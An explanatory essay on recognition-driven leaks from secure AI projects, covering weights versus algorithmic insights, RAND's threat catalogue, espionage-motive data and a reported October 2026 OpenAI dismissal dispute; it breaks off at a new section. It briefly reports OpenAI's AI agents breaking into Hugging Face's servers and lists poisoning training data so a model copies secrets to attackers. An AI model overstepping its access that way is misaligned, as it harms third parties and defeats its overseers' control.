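# How the pursuit of recognition, recruits and funding leaks secrets from AI projects

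## What an AI project keeps secret

A secure AI project is an AI developer, or part of one, that deliberately keeps some of its technical work from outsiders. Most companies behind the leading AI models do this to some degree. But their researchers build careers on work that other people know about, and the companies attract recruits and investors by showing what they can do. Talks, papers, job interviews and investor pitches can therefore reveal details that the project meant to keep secret. How easily that happens depends first on what the secrets are.

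An AI project's most important secrets are its model weights and its algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as very large files. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. A developer can lock up the weights, but insights spread through the ordinary working lives of the people who use them.

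### Weights

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who has those numbers and the machines to run them has the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model that the Beijing company released in July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

Moonshot gave that file away. A company that wants to keep its own weights secret is helped by their size and by the fact that they sit in a known place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them out and the transfer would show up in the network traffic. It called these limits preliminary. It also requires two people to authorise access. If the cap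 were one megabyte a second, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take about 18 days to copy out, while a page of text would take a few thousandths of a second.

### Insights

An algorithmic insight often fits on a page. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, sorts insights by the stage at which they help. Some improve training itself, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Others apply after the main training run, and the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model's behaviour. A third group makes a finished model cheaper or better to run. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. RAND's definition of an insight excludes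 weights, raw data sets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public.

An insight can be short enough to remember from a conversation. In 2022, researchers chose to publish one about how best to divide a fixed computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. They concluded that developers should spend more of the budget on data and less on size. When RAND's researchers sorted their experts' comments about insights, they also included knowledge of what does not work. A developer gains this knowledge through failed experiments, which a rival who obtained it could skip.

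The same insight usually exists in several places. A training method sits in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides for the leadership and the memory of everyone who worked on it. A hacker might steal the code, a thief might take the laptop with the documents, and a friendly stranger at a conference might learn the main idea from an engineer. An earlier RAND study, from 2024, set the rule that weights should stay on servers and never on laptops. No developer could apply such a rule to insights, because staff need them to do their jobs. The two kinds of secret also overlap a little, since anyone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

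Developers differ in which of the two they guard. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot released a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure along with Kimi K3. But even developers that release their weights tend to withhold something. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

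Companies in general disclose little, and they are disclosing less over time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of thirteen developers, gave Google, OpenAI and four others no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and lists training data and training compute among the subjects companies disclose least about. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, because the index's makers tightened the criteria for several indicators that year. A low score also shows only that a company published little. The company may be guarding a technique, or it may have another reason, such as the copyright status of its data.

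### What makes an insight hard to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties to judge how hard an insight is to guard, and two more to judge how much a thief would want it. FrontierOrg, an invented company in their report, can serve as a test case. Its training team has found a recipe, a combination of techniques and settings, that reaches a given level of ability with far less computing power than competitors need. A researcher on another team, who is deciding what training data to prioritise, asks how the recipe depends on the data. Her colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Suppose the core of the recipe fits in a few sentences.

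The first problem is the recipe's small size. The smaller and simpler an insight is, the harder it is to protect, because one person can memorise it. A custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to memorise.

Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. The training engineers need the recipe. The researcher who asked about it needed only a summary of how it responds to different data, and most others in the channel didn't need even that, so FrontierOrg has multiplied its risk of a leak for no benefit.

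The insight's medium, meaning the form and place in which it exists, determines which kinds of theft can work. The recipe is now in a code repository, on a commercial messaging service, on a laptop and in many people's memories. An attacker who breaks into any account with access to the messaging channel gets the whole recipe, and the company cannot find out afterwards how many copies exist.

Observability is the one property on which the recipe does well. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from the product. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, is easy to notice once such a model is on sale. A training trick may leave no visible trace, and FrontierOrg's customers would see a capable model at a good price without learning how the company trained it. For an insight of this sort, what insiders say and write matters all the more, because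 a competitor who cannot work it out from the product has to get it from people or their files. (An insider here is anyone with authorised access to a project's secrets, including contractors and executives.)

The recipe's value to a thief depends on its transferability, or how well it works on other models, hardware and tasks. If it relies on peculiarities of FrontierOrg's own chips, few rivals could use it. Its value also depends on its shelf life, which ends when general progress overtakes the recipe or somebody else discovers it independently. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, if the recipe halves the computing needed, the rest of the field would catch up in about eight months even without a leak, though FrontierOrg could only guess at the date.

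Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and the amount of information needed to convey it. Their main example is the transformer, whose central idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They base this view on examples and on what participants told them, and nobody has measured the link across a sample of insights.

### How RAND's experts ranked the threats

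The RAND team centred its account of the threats on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten through written assessments. The team also interviewed eight experts at greater length and searched the literature for documented cases. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each method of attack was feasible for attackers at five levels of capability, from a lone amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. They judged in the same way whether defences would help. The team converted the totals to a five-point scale and looked for areas where the attackers' abilities exceeded the defences.

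The resulting catalogue has 44 methods of attack, or "vectors", which range from unpatched software to military seizure of a building. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones are there mostly because people can communicate an insight in ways that they could never communicate a terabyte of numbers:

- elicitation, which means drawing out protected information through conversation that seems innocent
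- former employees, who take what they know with them
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen or whiteboard in person
- surveillance from outside a building, for example through a window
- surveillance from inside, with hidden microphones or cameras
- poisoning of training data, so that a model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach.

The experts put human intelligence first among the categories of threat. It covers every way of getting secrets through people, including bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a job candidate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see a major risk in employees letting something slip in casual conversation, at social events or in conference presentations, and say technical controls alone cannot deal with it. They give reasons particular to AI research, whose culture prizes open discussion and whose researchers may not know which details are secret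 and which they could publish. People who leave a company may not realise that what they remember is proprietary. The team also lists drafts of conference talks, papers under submission and grant applications under poorly secured copies of sensitive data.

The experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because such attacks rely on the defender's lapses.

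All of this is expert judgement, not a count of incidents. The panel also leaned heavily towards security. RAND lists four participants from security engineering, four from security leadership, three from the study of human-intelligence attacks and one from AI research. Participants' backgrounds seem to have affected their views, at least about defences. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted that elaborate physical protections were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The published report gives the ranking without the scores, so readers cannot tell how far ahead human intelligence was.

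The evidence for the categories closest to careless talk is thinner still. The entry on elicitation explains the technique but gives no case from an AI company. The entry on former employees gives one, a 2025 US indictment alleging that a man who later founded his own firm had deliberately copied proprietary files. Human intelligence ranks first, but it covers both recruited spies and engineers who talk too freely over a drink, so the ranking does not show how much of the danger comes from people who only want credit for their work. The experts' view is a good reason to look for such cases, but it does not establish how common they are.

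### Who wants the secrets, and whether they should be secret

Rival companies have the most obvious motive, since a better technique saves them money on every model they train afterwards. States have a strategic motive, because a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips can partly compensate with more efficient methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights as a lever in great-power competition.

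Developers of open models also stand to gain from leaks. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models matched the abilities of the best closed ones a little over four months later, and a technique leaked from a closed laboratory could shorten that lag. The developers might then publish the technique in a technical report, making it available to everyone. Many of these parties would never set out to steal an insight but would use one they came across in a talk or a paper.

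An insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the recipient still needs computing power, data and capable engineers to use it. A thief who lacks these could sell the insight to somebody who has them.

People in the field disagree about which insights should be secret. The case for secrecy is strongest where a technique could help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. Methods that improve a model after its main training run are a particular worry, because a small team can apply them cheaply to a model that anyone can download. But a technique that improves medical reasoning may do more good the more widely it spreads, and publication lets other scientists check and extend the work. Secrecy also achieves little when several groups are close to the same discovery.

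Most insights fall between these cases, because they make AI systems better or cheaper at nearly everything. The RAND report calls the question of whether to spread or restrict such insights "highly contested" and says the answer is likely to change as AI's abilities do. It takes no side and leaves each organisation to decide what to protect. A company's list of secrets therefore reflects its commercial interests as well as any danger to the public, and a leak that ends the company's lead may not harm anyone else.

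## What counts as a leak for recognition

A recognition leak is a disclosure of protected details that somebody makes to gain standing, recruits or funding, rather than to help a rival or expose wrongdoing. A detail is protected if the organisation has decided to keep it from outsiders, even if only for commercial reasons. Three things distinguish a recognition leak from other disclosures: what the discloser hoped to gain, who the intended recipient was, and whether the organisation had authorised the disclosure.

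| | Hoped-for gain | Intended recipient | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition leak | Standing, recruits or funding | Peers, friends, job candidates, investors or the public | No, or at least not that detail |
| Espionage | Money, a cause, relief from a threat, or the recipient's favour | A rival or a foreign state | No |
| Whistleblowing | An end to wrongdoing or danger | Somebody who can act on it, or the public | Usually not, though the law may protect it |
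| Carelessness | None | None | No |
| Authorised publicity | Standing, recruits or funding | Peers, job candidates, investors or the public | Yes |

Whether a disclosure counts as a leak for recognition depends on what the discloser wanted and believed at the time. If an engineer explains a method to a friendly stranger at a conference because she enjoys being the expert, she has made a recognition leak, even if the stranger is spying for a foreign intelligence service. She would be committing espionage only if she knew whom she was helping. An insider who knowingly helps a rival because he enjoys its praise is a spy, even though his motive is vanity.

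A conference speaker who adds a protected detail to make her talk more impressive has made a recognition leak, even if she didn't know the detail was protected. Her ignorance affects both how much blame she deserves and the remedy, since a clear list of secrets would have stopped her but would not stop a speaker who knowingly broke the rule. Careless disclosures, such as leaving a shared folder open or sending a file to the wrong address, don't count because they do nothing for the person who makes them.

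Whistleblowing is harder to separate from leaking for recognition, partly because its legal meaning is narrower than its everyday one. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, says in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that the law protects California employees from dismissal when they take their concerns to the government, law enforcement or somebody inside the company, but not when they go to the press or private third parties. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for broader protection in an open letter covered in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wanted AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Somebody who does this may have no legal protection, but that doesn't mean she is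 seeking recognition, so the definition depends on her purpose rather than her legal position.

Purposes are often mixed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why government leakers leak* describes three well-known American leakers. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave a secret history of the Vietnam War to *The New York Times* in 1971, hoped to prompt congressional hearings and expected to go to prison for life. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official who secretly guided *The Washington Post*'s reporters during the Nixon years, resented Nixon for passing him over for FBI director. Edward House, an adviser who was losing influence with President Woodrow Wilson, leaked to reporters at the Paris Peace Conference to regain a role in the negotiations.

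One rough test is whether the person would still have disclosed the information if nobody could ever connect it with them. Felt may have acted out of hurt pride, but he was not using the leak to raise his standing, since he kept his part secret until shortly before his death. House came closest of the three to leaking for recognition, because he needed the reporters to know that he had the information.

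### When a company gives away its own secret

An employee who leaks for recognition gets the benefit, which may be an invitation, a job offer or the admiration of her field, while her employer bears most of the harm by losing part of its lead. A company that reveals a technique to impress investors or recruits gets the benefit and also bears the harm, so the exchange could be sensible. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3, for example, was authorised publicity.

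But a company can approve an event without approving every detail disclosed there. Suppose FrontierOrg, the invented company from RAND's report, is raising money. Its chief executive approves a presentation in which one slide states how much the secret training recipe saves and names the technique behind it. If she weighed the risk and left the technique in, the slide is publicity, though perhaps unwise. If nobody noticed the technique was there, the company has leaked its own secret, and disciplining indiscreet staff would not have prevented it because no employee disobeyed an instruction.

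The definition is weakest when the person seeking recognition can also authorise the disclosure. Governments have long had this problem. Theodore Roosevelt leaked constantly to reporters to influence how they portrayed him, and the law professor Mary-Rose Papandrea told The Christian Science Monitor that leaks from the top are part of the way government works. It is fairer to treat a chief executive's disclosure as authorised only if she followed her company's process for releasing details of that kind. A founder who blurts out a technique over dinner has then leaked it. If she could authorise a disclosure simply by making it, nothing she told an investor could count as a leak.

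### Jack Teixeira and his online friends

The case that best fits the definition comes from the US military. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the internet for his online friends, without authorisation. Val LeTellier, a former CIA case officer, wrote about Teixeira's motives in May 2023 for ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances. LeTellier thought Teixeira mainly wanted to impress these friends and boost his ego.

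LeTellier, writing soon after the arrest, reached his view partly by elimination. He saw no sign that Teixeira leaked out of anger with his employer, and little evidence that boredom, depression or frustration drove him. He left open whether Teixeira was an anomaly or an early example of a new type of insider. He expected such a type, if it exists, to be hard to detect, because Teixeira had shown few of the usual warning signs, and he thought foreign services might learn to steer people like him.

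The case shows how broad "standing" has to be. A researcher who shows off to her peers may get a better job, whereas Teixeira's reward, on LeTellier's account, was the esteem of a group of friends. Winning an argument can be a similar reward. An engineer who posts an internal chart to a public forum because a stranger told her she was wrong trades the chart for other people's acceptance that she was right. The definition covers her too, even if she feels that she is only correcting an error.

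LeTellier saw no sign that Teixeira wanted to help an adversary, but he still called the case "incredibly damaging".

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on AI safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Early reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

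OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and alleged a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In a statement reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and a research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had since made.

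Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the investigation began after a September news article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. They had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI considered unapproved, though the company said this was not its only reason for dismissing them.

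OpenAI's position has some merit even if everyone involved meant well. A company cannot protect a design if each employee decides which outsiders may hear about it, and it cannot check what an employee disclosed in messages that no longer exist.

The three researchers dispute the account. In a joint letter described by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak up. Each gave a different account of the reason OpenAI had offered:

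- Korbak said that the company told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The letter, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), describes him as having taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
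- Wang said that the company cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

Neither side's account settles the matter. OpenAI has not publicly described the information or what it believes each person did with it, and METR declined to comment to NPR. Only the researchers have described their exit conversations.

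Of the three questions, only the one about the recipient has even a partial answer. The reported suspicion concerns an outside safety researcher, not a competitor. At least for Korbak, whose job included talking to outsiders, the dispute centres on whether OpenAI had authorised the contact. As for motive, the researchers say they wanted AI systems to stay open to human monitoring and more collaboration across the field. In the reported statements, OpenAI cites broken rules and lost trust but does not accuse them of seeking credit. Wang's case, as she describes it, may not involve a disclosure to anyone.

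It isn't evidence that these three sought prestige that safety researchers care what their peers think of them, or that inside knowledge makes a person interesting company. The same could be said of almost any conversation between two people in one field. Disappearing messages aren't good evidence either, because people use them to keep private conversations off their phones as well as to hide misconduct. Better evidence would be a message in which one of them enjoyed being the source of the news, or a disclosure that went well beyond what the safety work required and brought some credit to the person who made it.

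It is also too early to call the researchers whistleblowers. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, but Nolan points out that nobody had shown a link between the information allegedly shared and the company's safety incidents. The researchers themselves say they did not leak company secrets. For now, the case should be classed separately, as an alleged disclosure with disputed authorisation and no established motive of recognition. OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 belongs in the same category, since the company alleged a leak and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

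A company that misjudges the motive could choose the wrong remedy. If the three acted out of concern about safety, offering them more credit for their work would have changed nothing, while clearer rules for talking to outside evaluators might have prevented the dispute.

### The same sentence, said to four people

Suppose a FrontierOrg engineer says, "We halved our training costs by putting the hardest data last." Assume the sentence is true and protected, and that it contains the core of the company's recipe. She might say it to a spy, a friend, a job candidate or a regulator.

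The information is the same each time, and she cannot take it back. Any of the four could repeat it word for word an hour later.

How to interpret the engineer's sentence depends on who is listening and what she knows about them. If she knows that the man she is talking to works for a rival, she is betraying her employer. If he has introduced himself as an admirer of her papers, she is showing off, and only he knows that it is espionage. With a friend, she might be boasting or just describing her week, and the two could sound identical on a recording.

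She tells the candidate because she wants to hire him. FrontierOrg may have asked her to make the work sound exciting, so she may believe she is doing her job. The company would benefit too if he joined, but telling him is still a recognition leak unless the company has cleared that detail for interviews. The candidate may also be interviewing with competitors, and he has no obligation to FrontierOrg unless he has signed an agreement.

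Telling a regulator is not a leak if the engineer is answering an official request through a channel her company has approved, although the secret is then on one more organisation's computers and could leak from there. If she volunteers the sentence at a reception to impress an official, it is a recognition leak. If she brings it to the same official because she thinks the method is dangerous, she is a whistleblower.

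A security team can therefore infer a good deal from the listener's identity about where the information will go next, but rather little about why the engineer disclosed it. The team needs to know the likely destination to estimate the damage, and the motive to prevent another leak. An engineer who wanted to impress a job candidate needs to know what she may say in interviews, while one who knowingly met a spy requires a different response.

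### The argument that these leaks are serious

The case for treating recognition leaks as a serious problem for secure AI projects rests on five premises:

1. The desire for recognition moves insiders to disclose secrets often enough to matter.
2. Research careers and AI companies reward disclosure.
3. Talks, hiring and fundraising carry protected details to rivals.
4. Rivals can use what they hear.
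5. Controls can reduce these leaks at a cost that research can bear.

The first premise is about people who seek standing. Records of past leaks and espionage can help test it if investigators recorded motives with some care, but the OpenAI case shows that they may often fail to do so. Neither premise implies the other. Nearly all members of a profession that rewards openness can still keep the secrets that matter, and a man like Teixeira can leak without any professional reward.

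The third premise could hold even if the first were false, because a company can reveal too much in a presentation to investors without any employee seeking recognition. Evidence for the third premise has to trace a protected detail all the way to a rival who received it. A revealing talk is not enough if the speaker's employer had cleared everything in it, or if competitors already knew what it revealed.

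How much harm recognition leaks do depends largely on the fourth premise. A rival may learn only that a method works (an existence proof) and still have to discover how. Or it may hear how but lack the tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that talks and documents do not fully convey. Recognition leaks could be common and still do little harm if hints of this kind save a rival very little time, but a few could do a lot of harm if they save it months of failed experiments.

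The fifth premise is about whether anything should be done. Even if the first four are true, the available controls could do more damage than the leaks by slowing research, driving away good staff or keeping safety problems from people who could help fix them. In that case, a sensible project would accept some leaks.

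## How often recognition has been the motive

Among Americans caught spying or leaking, recognition was fairly often one motive among several, but almost never the main one. These cases are the best public evidence on motives, and they don't establish the bold version of the first premise, which is that many security breaches came from people who wanted recognition rather than from spies. The evidence is much thinner on loose talk, where most recognition leaks would be.

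### The American espionage files

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC) has kept a database of American spies since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used it to study 209 people who committed espionage or closely related offences. Most passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to. Seven were leakers, who gave secrets to the press or to others with no right to have them.

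Researchers read press reports, biographies and published case histories, and coded each person's motives with the help of a detailed codebook. A person could have several. Herbig then grouped the cases by the year in which the offence began:

| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 22 | 20 |
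| Ingratiation | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Recognition or ego | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Thrills | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Coercion | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| **All motives** | 100 | 129 | 134 |
| **People** | 68 | 74 | 67 |

These are counts of motives, so one person can appear in several rows, but only once in each. Recognition therefore played some part for 18 of the 67 people in the latest group (27%), compared with 2 of 68 in the earliest.

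Recognition looks far weaker as a main motive. It was the only motive for two of the 209 people, and the coders never ranked it first for anyone with more than one motive. Money was the only or leading motive for 102.

Part of the rise in recognition may come from the coders recording more motives per person, about 1.5 for the earliest group and 2 for the latest, which made them more likely to include minor ones. This cannot explain the whole rise, because recognition also grew as a share of all motives, from 2% to 13%. The mix of offences changed too, as the authorities increasingly treated leaks, illegal exports and theft of trade secrets as espionage. The numbers are also small. If the coders had listed recognition for 13 people in the latest group instead of 18, its share of that group's motives would have been 10%.

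They could easily have judged five cases differently. They had no interviews to work from, and Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime, since spies tend to describe their motives generously after their arrest, but for some spies only later accounts exist. Relying on those accounts could hide some recognition seekers, because wanting to help a country sounds better than wanting applause. Recognition seekers could also be overcounted, because it is easy to attribute a disgraced person's crime to ego.

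Herbig also defines recognition broadly, as a desire to be recognised and rewarded for one's accomplishments or talents. This includes wanting a promotion or a better job, as well as the private satisfaction of acting as an expert for somebody one admires. Many of the 18 may therefore be ordinary spies who enjoyed a foreign service's praise, and their cases would not count as recognition leaks.

Other people who resemble recognition leakers may be counted under a different motive. Herbig discusses John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who acted as an expert source for journalists, under ingratiation. By her account, he got carried away with the role and gave them classified information, including the names of CIA officers. An engineer who says too much at a conference has more in common with a man who enjoys being the expert than with most of the spies in the database.

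*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study that divides the motives differently, examined 83 people who had removed Defense Department material without permission. All had been arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately, and a third settled their disagreements. They found at least one motive for 79 people. Money was the most common, with 40 people, followed by ideology with 25, and revenge and a wish for better career opportunities with 13 each. Eleven people wanted "thrills and/or fame", a category that combines enjoyment of danger with the wish to be known.

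The study has no separate row for recognition, so it gives only a rough ceiling. If everybody in the career and excitement rows wanted recognition, and nobody was in both, the total would be 24 of 79 people, or 30%. That is close to Herbig's 27%, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the two studies share cases and both depend largely on what reporters and courts made public.

### When money and vanity mix

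Gregg Bergersen, who analysed weapons sales at the Pentagon, was thinking about retirement when he met Tai Shen Kuo at a party in 2006. Kuo, a businessman from Louisiana, was secretly collecting information for a contact in the Chinese government. He took Bergersen to restaurants and to Las Vegas, where he paid for Bergersen's gambling. He also offered to make Bergersen a partner in a defence consulting firm he claimed to be setting up in Taiwan, and Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan. A camera that the FBI had hidden in one of Kuo's rental cars filmed Kuo putting a bundle of folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket in return for seeing a classified report, while Bergersen worried aloud that he would go to jail. A court later sentenced Bergersen to 57 months in prison.

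Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, although Bergersen denied it and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. She then lists his wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps just as important, the recognition and career boost he expected from the partnership Kuo offered. That partnership would have both paid him and shown others that he was a valuable expert, and it is impossible to tell from the record how much each mattered to him.

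The motive of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the Soviet Union the names of people secretly working for the Americans, is harder to classify. He began because he wanted $50,000 to pay his debts, so a coder would naturally record it as money. But in later interviews, which Herbig quotes at second hand, he said he had cared less about what the money could buy than about what it showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure."

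A psychiatrist who interviewed three other convicted spies similarly concluded that a fear of failure usually lies beneath the wish for money. This may be true of many spies, but it makes the first premise impossible to test. If everyone who wants money really wants to feel successful, then recognition is behind nearly every case and no record could count against the premise. A more useful question is whether Ames would have sold the names if nobody could have connected him with the sale. He probably would have, because the money would have paid his debts and reassured him about himself even if his buyers had never learned his name.

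Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force officer, did need recognition. He missed a promotion to wing commander at the beginning of 1948 and offered his services to the Soviet Union within a year. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes how his case officer skilfully flattered him, telling him that he now held the rank of major general in Soviet intelligence. Over caviar, a Soviet general praised his achievements and told him he had earned three medals. The honours were probably just encouragement, but Wennerström was proud of them and kept spying until his arrest in 1963.

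Camp judges that ego was Wennerström's main motive. He told investigators that he had wanted to correct a military imbalance between the superpowers, but they did not believe him and suggested greed, blackmail or ego instead. Camp wrote the study as graduate coursework and relied on published books, so her judgement is limited by how much access earlier authors had to him. The flattery is strong evidence of why he continued but weaker evidence of why he started, since he volunteered before he had received any.

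Wennerström's motive was also unusual among the cases Camp chose. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams examined ten spies, including Wennerström and Ames, and found that financial gain had motivated seven of them. Money was also a motive in five of the seven cases they examined of theft or sabotage by insiders at nuclear facilities. One of the thieves, Leonid Smirnov, took highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant because he hoped to buy a new stove and refrigerator. Neither set is a random sample. The nuclear cases are also a poor guide to researchers' behaviour, because an engineer can improve her reputation by explaining a clever method, and a thief gains no such credit by telling people about the uranium he stole.

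### What psychologists say about people who leak

Ursula Wilder has written two articles for the CIA's journal on the psychology of insiders who betray secrets. In the first, *Why Spy?* (Wilder, 2017), she argues that self-interested espionage requires a troubled personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. Narcissists, the personality type closest to the recognition seeker, combine a grand view of themselves with hidden insecurity. They constantly seek affirmation, so anyone whose admiration they want can easily manipulate them.

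Her case of William Kampiles shows how a wish for recognition can lead to a serious loss even when the person wants it from his own employer. Kampiles joined the CIA in 1977, at 22, hoping to become a case officer, who recruits and runs spies. The agency turned him down and made him a watch officer, a job he despised. He smuggled out a technical manual for the KH-11, a secret American spy satellite, partly to get his supervisor into trouble. After he resigned, he sold it to the Soviet Union for $3,000. He vaguely imagined that a daring operation of his own would persuade the CIA to use him as a double agent against Moscow. Back in the United States, he told a former colleague that he had met the Soviets, then wrote him a letter offering the agency the full story. The letter led to an FBI investigation.

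Wilder classes Kampiles as immature rather than narcissistic. Kampiles took money and had a grudge, so a researcher coding his case could have recorded three or four motives. But his letter makes little sense unless he wanted credit, because a spy who cared only about the $3,000 would have kept quiet.

After the Ames case, the CIA surveyed 1,790 of its employees about security. They ranked emotional instability first among the causes of espionage, and said it included thwarted ambition, loneliness and the feeling of being "unrecognized and unrewarded". People who work with secrets therefore found it plausible that going unrecognized can lead to espionage, but this was only their opinion, and few of them are likely to have known a spy.

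The second article, *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), distinguishes espionage from leaking, defined as making classified information public without permission, and from "spilling", Wilder's word for unintended disclosure. An engineer who boasts to a friend does not fit well into any of these three categories.

Most leakers receive no money, so their rewards must come from somewhere else. Wilder thinks one source is the internet, where a person with a high opinion of himself can find admirers who urge him on, tell him he is serving a greater good or encourage him to take revenge on an employer that failed to appreciate him. Jack Teixeira, who leaked several years later, seems to fit this description well. An online audience can reward a leaker within minutes, while a conference speaker may wait months for an invitation or a job offer.

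Wilder does not count how many leakers behaved this way. Her evidence about online audiences comes partly from surveys of internet trolls, people who upset strangers for fun, and it is a guess that leakers resemble them. She limits both articles to self-serving people, leaving aside those who act from conscience. This is reasonable for her purpose, but it means nobody can use her work to estimate how many leakers are self-serving.

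A company also could not use Wilder's description to pick out future leakers. She points out that narcissistic traits are common among people who never do anything wrong, and that in moderation they help in sales, politics and intelligence work. The FBI arrested 20 people for espionage across 1984 and 1985, which she calls banner years, while more than 1.2 million Americans held active top-secret clearances in 2015. Betrayal is so rare that even a good test for vanity would flag thousands of loyal people for every spy.

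### Why boasting rarely enters the files

A person enters Herbig's database only if investigators found strong evidence of espionage or a related offence, and in most cases a prosecution followed. An engineer who says too much at a party might get a reprimand, but more often nobody who cares about the secret hears of it. American law also makes such talkers less likely to be counted. Herbig notes that the espionage statutes require rigorous proof of what the accused knew and intended, which makes it hard to charge someone who only wanted to sound important.

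The biographies of spies contain a few leaks of this kind, which became known only because the person later did something worse. According to Camp, Glenn Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union from 1980, had been showing classified photographs to friends and family since shortly after he enlisted. Jonathan Pollard, a civilian naval analyst who spied for Israel, had earlier won an assignment by inventing valuable contacts in South Africa. Once in the job, he gave classified information to a South African defence attaché without authorisation. Wilder suggests that he may have done this to keep up the lie about his contacts, which would make protecting his reputation the motive.

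Before their arrest, 21 of the 83 offenders in the study by Jaros and colleagues had talked to someone other than an accomplice or handler about what they were doing. Ten told friends, nine told colleagues, three told relatives and three told people they knew online. They talked even though they risked prison if a listener reported them, so people with much less to fear, such as researchers describing their own legitimate work, probably talk more freely. But some of the 21 may have been confessing, looking for advice or sounding out a possible recruit rather than boasting, and the study counts talk about the crime, which may not have revealed any secret.

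Wilder also acknowledges that researchers can study only the spies who get caught. An unknown number of successful spies are missing from the record as well, so completing it would not necessarily raise the share of recognition seekers. But the missing talkers probably outnumber the missing spies by a wide margin, because talking is much easier and much less likely to attract an investigation.

### Loose talk in the Manhattan Project

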